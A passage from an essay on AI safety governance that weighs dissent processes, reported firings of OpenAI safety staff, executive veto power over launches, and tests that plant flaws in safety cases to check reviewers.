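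Dissent can become a formality when the reviewer has little time. The outside review of DeepMind's safety argument for Gemini took about four person-months, and a colleague with two afternoons is unlikely to find as much. People may also write cautiously if they fear for their jobs. In October 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. The three had worked on safety and alignment, and one had co-led the safety cases programme. One of the three believed the reason was that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

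In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They say they acted within the company's norms, and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. The letter gives only their side and includes no example of anyone softening a dissent report. Still, a dissenter's job is to tell senior people that their plan is unsafe, and few will do it well if they think it could end their career.

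A company could test whether its dissenters are effective by planting errors in a draft safety case, such as a score from the wrong checkpoint or a missing tool, and counting how many they find. It could also publish how often a dissent led to another test or a change in a training run. Counting the reports they write would show very little, since nobody may act on them.

The remaining objection is that executives' vetoes are not independent of the company. Every veto holder named in OpenAI's guidelines is one of its leaders, with much the same commercial interests as the others. These leaders have stopped expensive work before. They paused training twice, and the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports a cancelled launch. But these decisions don't show what happens when one leader objects and the rest want to continue. The board's committee could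 record such cases and let outside auditors read the record.

Giving an outsider a veto would make the verdict more independent, but the outsider would have to know the model well enough to use the veto sensibly. Bank supervisors ask for competence as well as influence in an "effective challenge" for the same reason. To find out whether outsiders would judge better, a company could take 20 old safety cases, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and give all 20 to its executives and to an outside panel. If the executives blocked as many of the flawed cases as the outsiders did, there would be less reason to worry about their position in the company. The executives might be more careful in an exercise than with a launch date approaching, so the company should also include a few flawed cases among the real ones they review.
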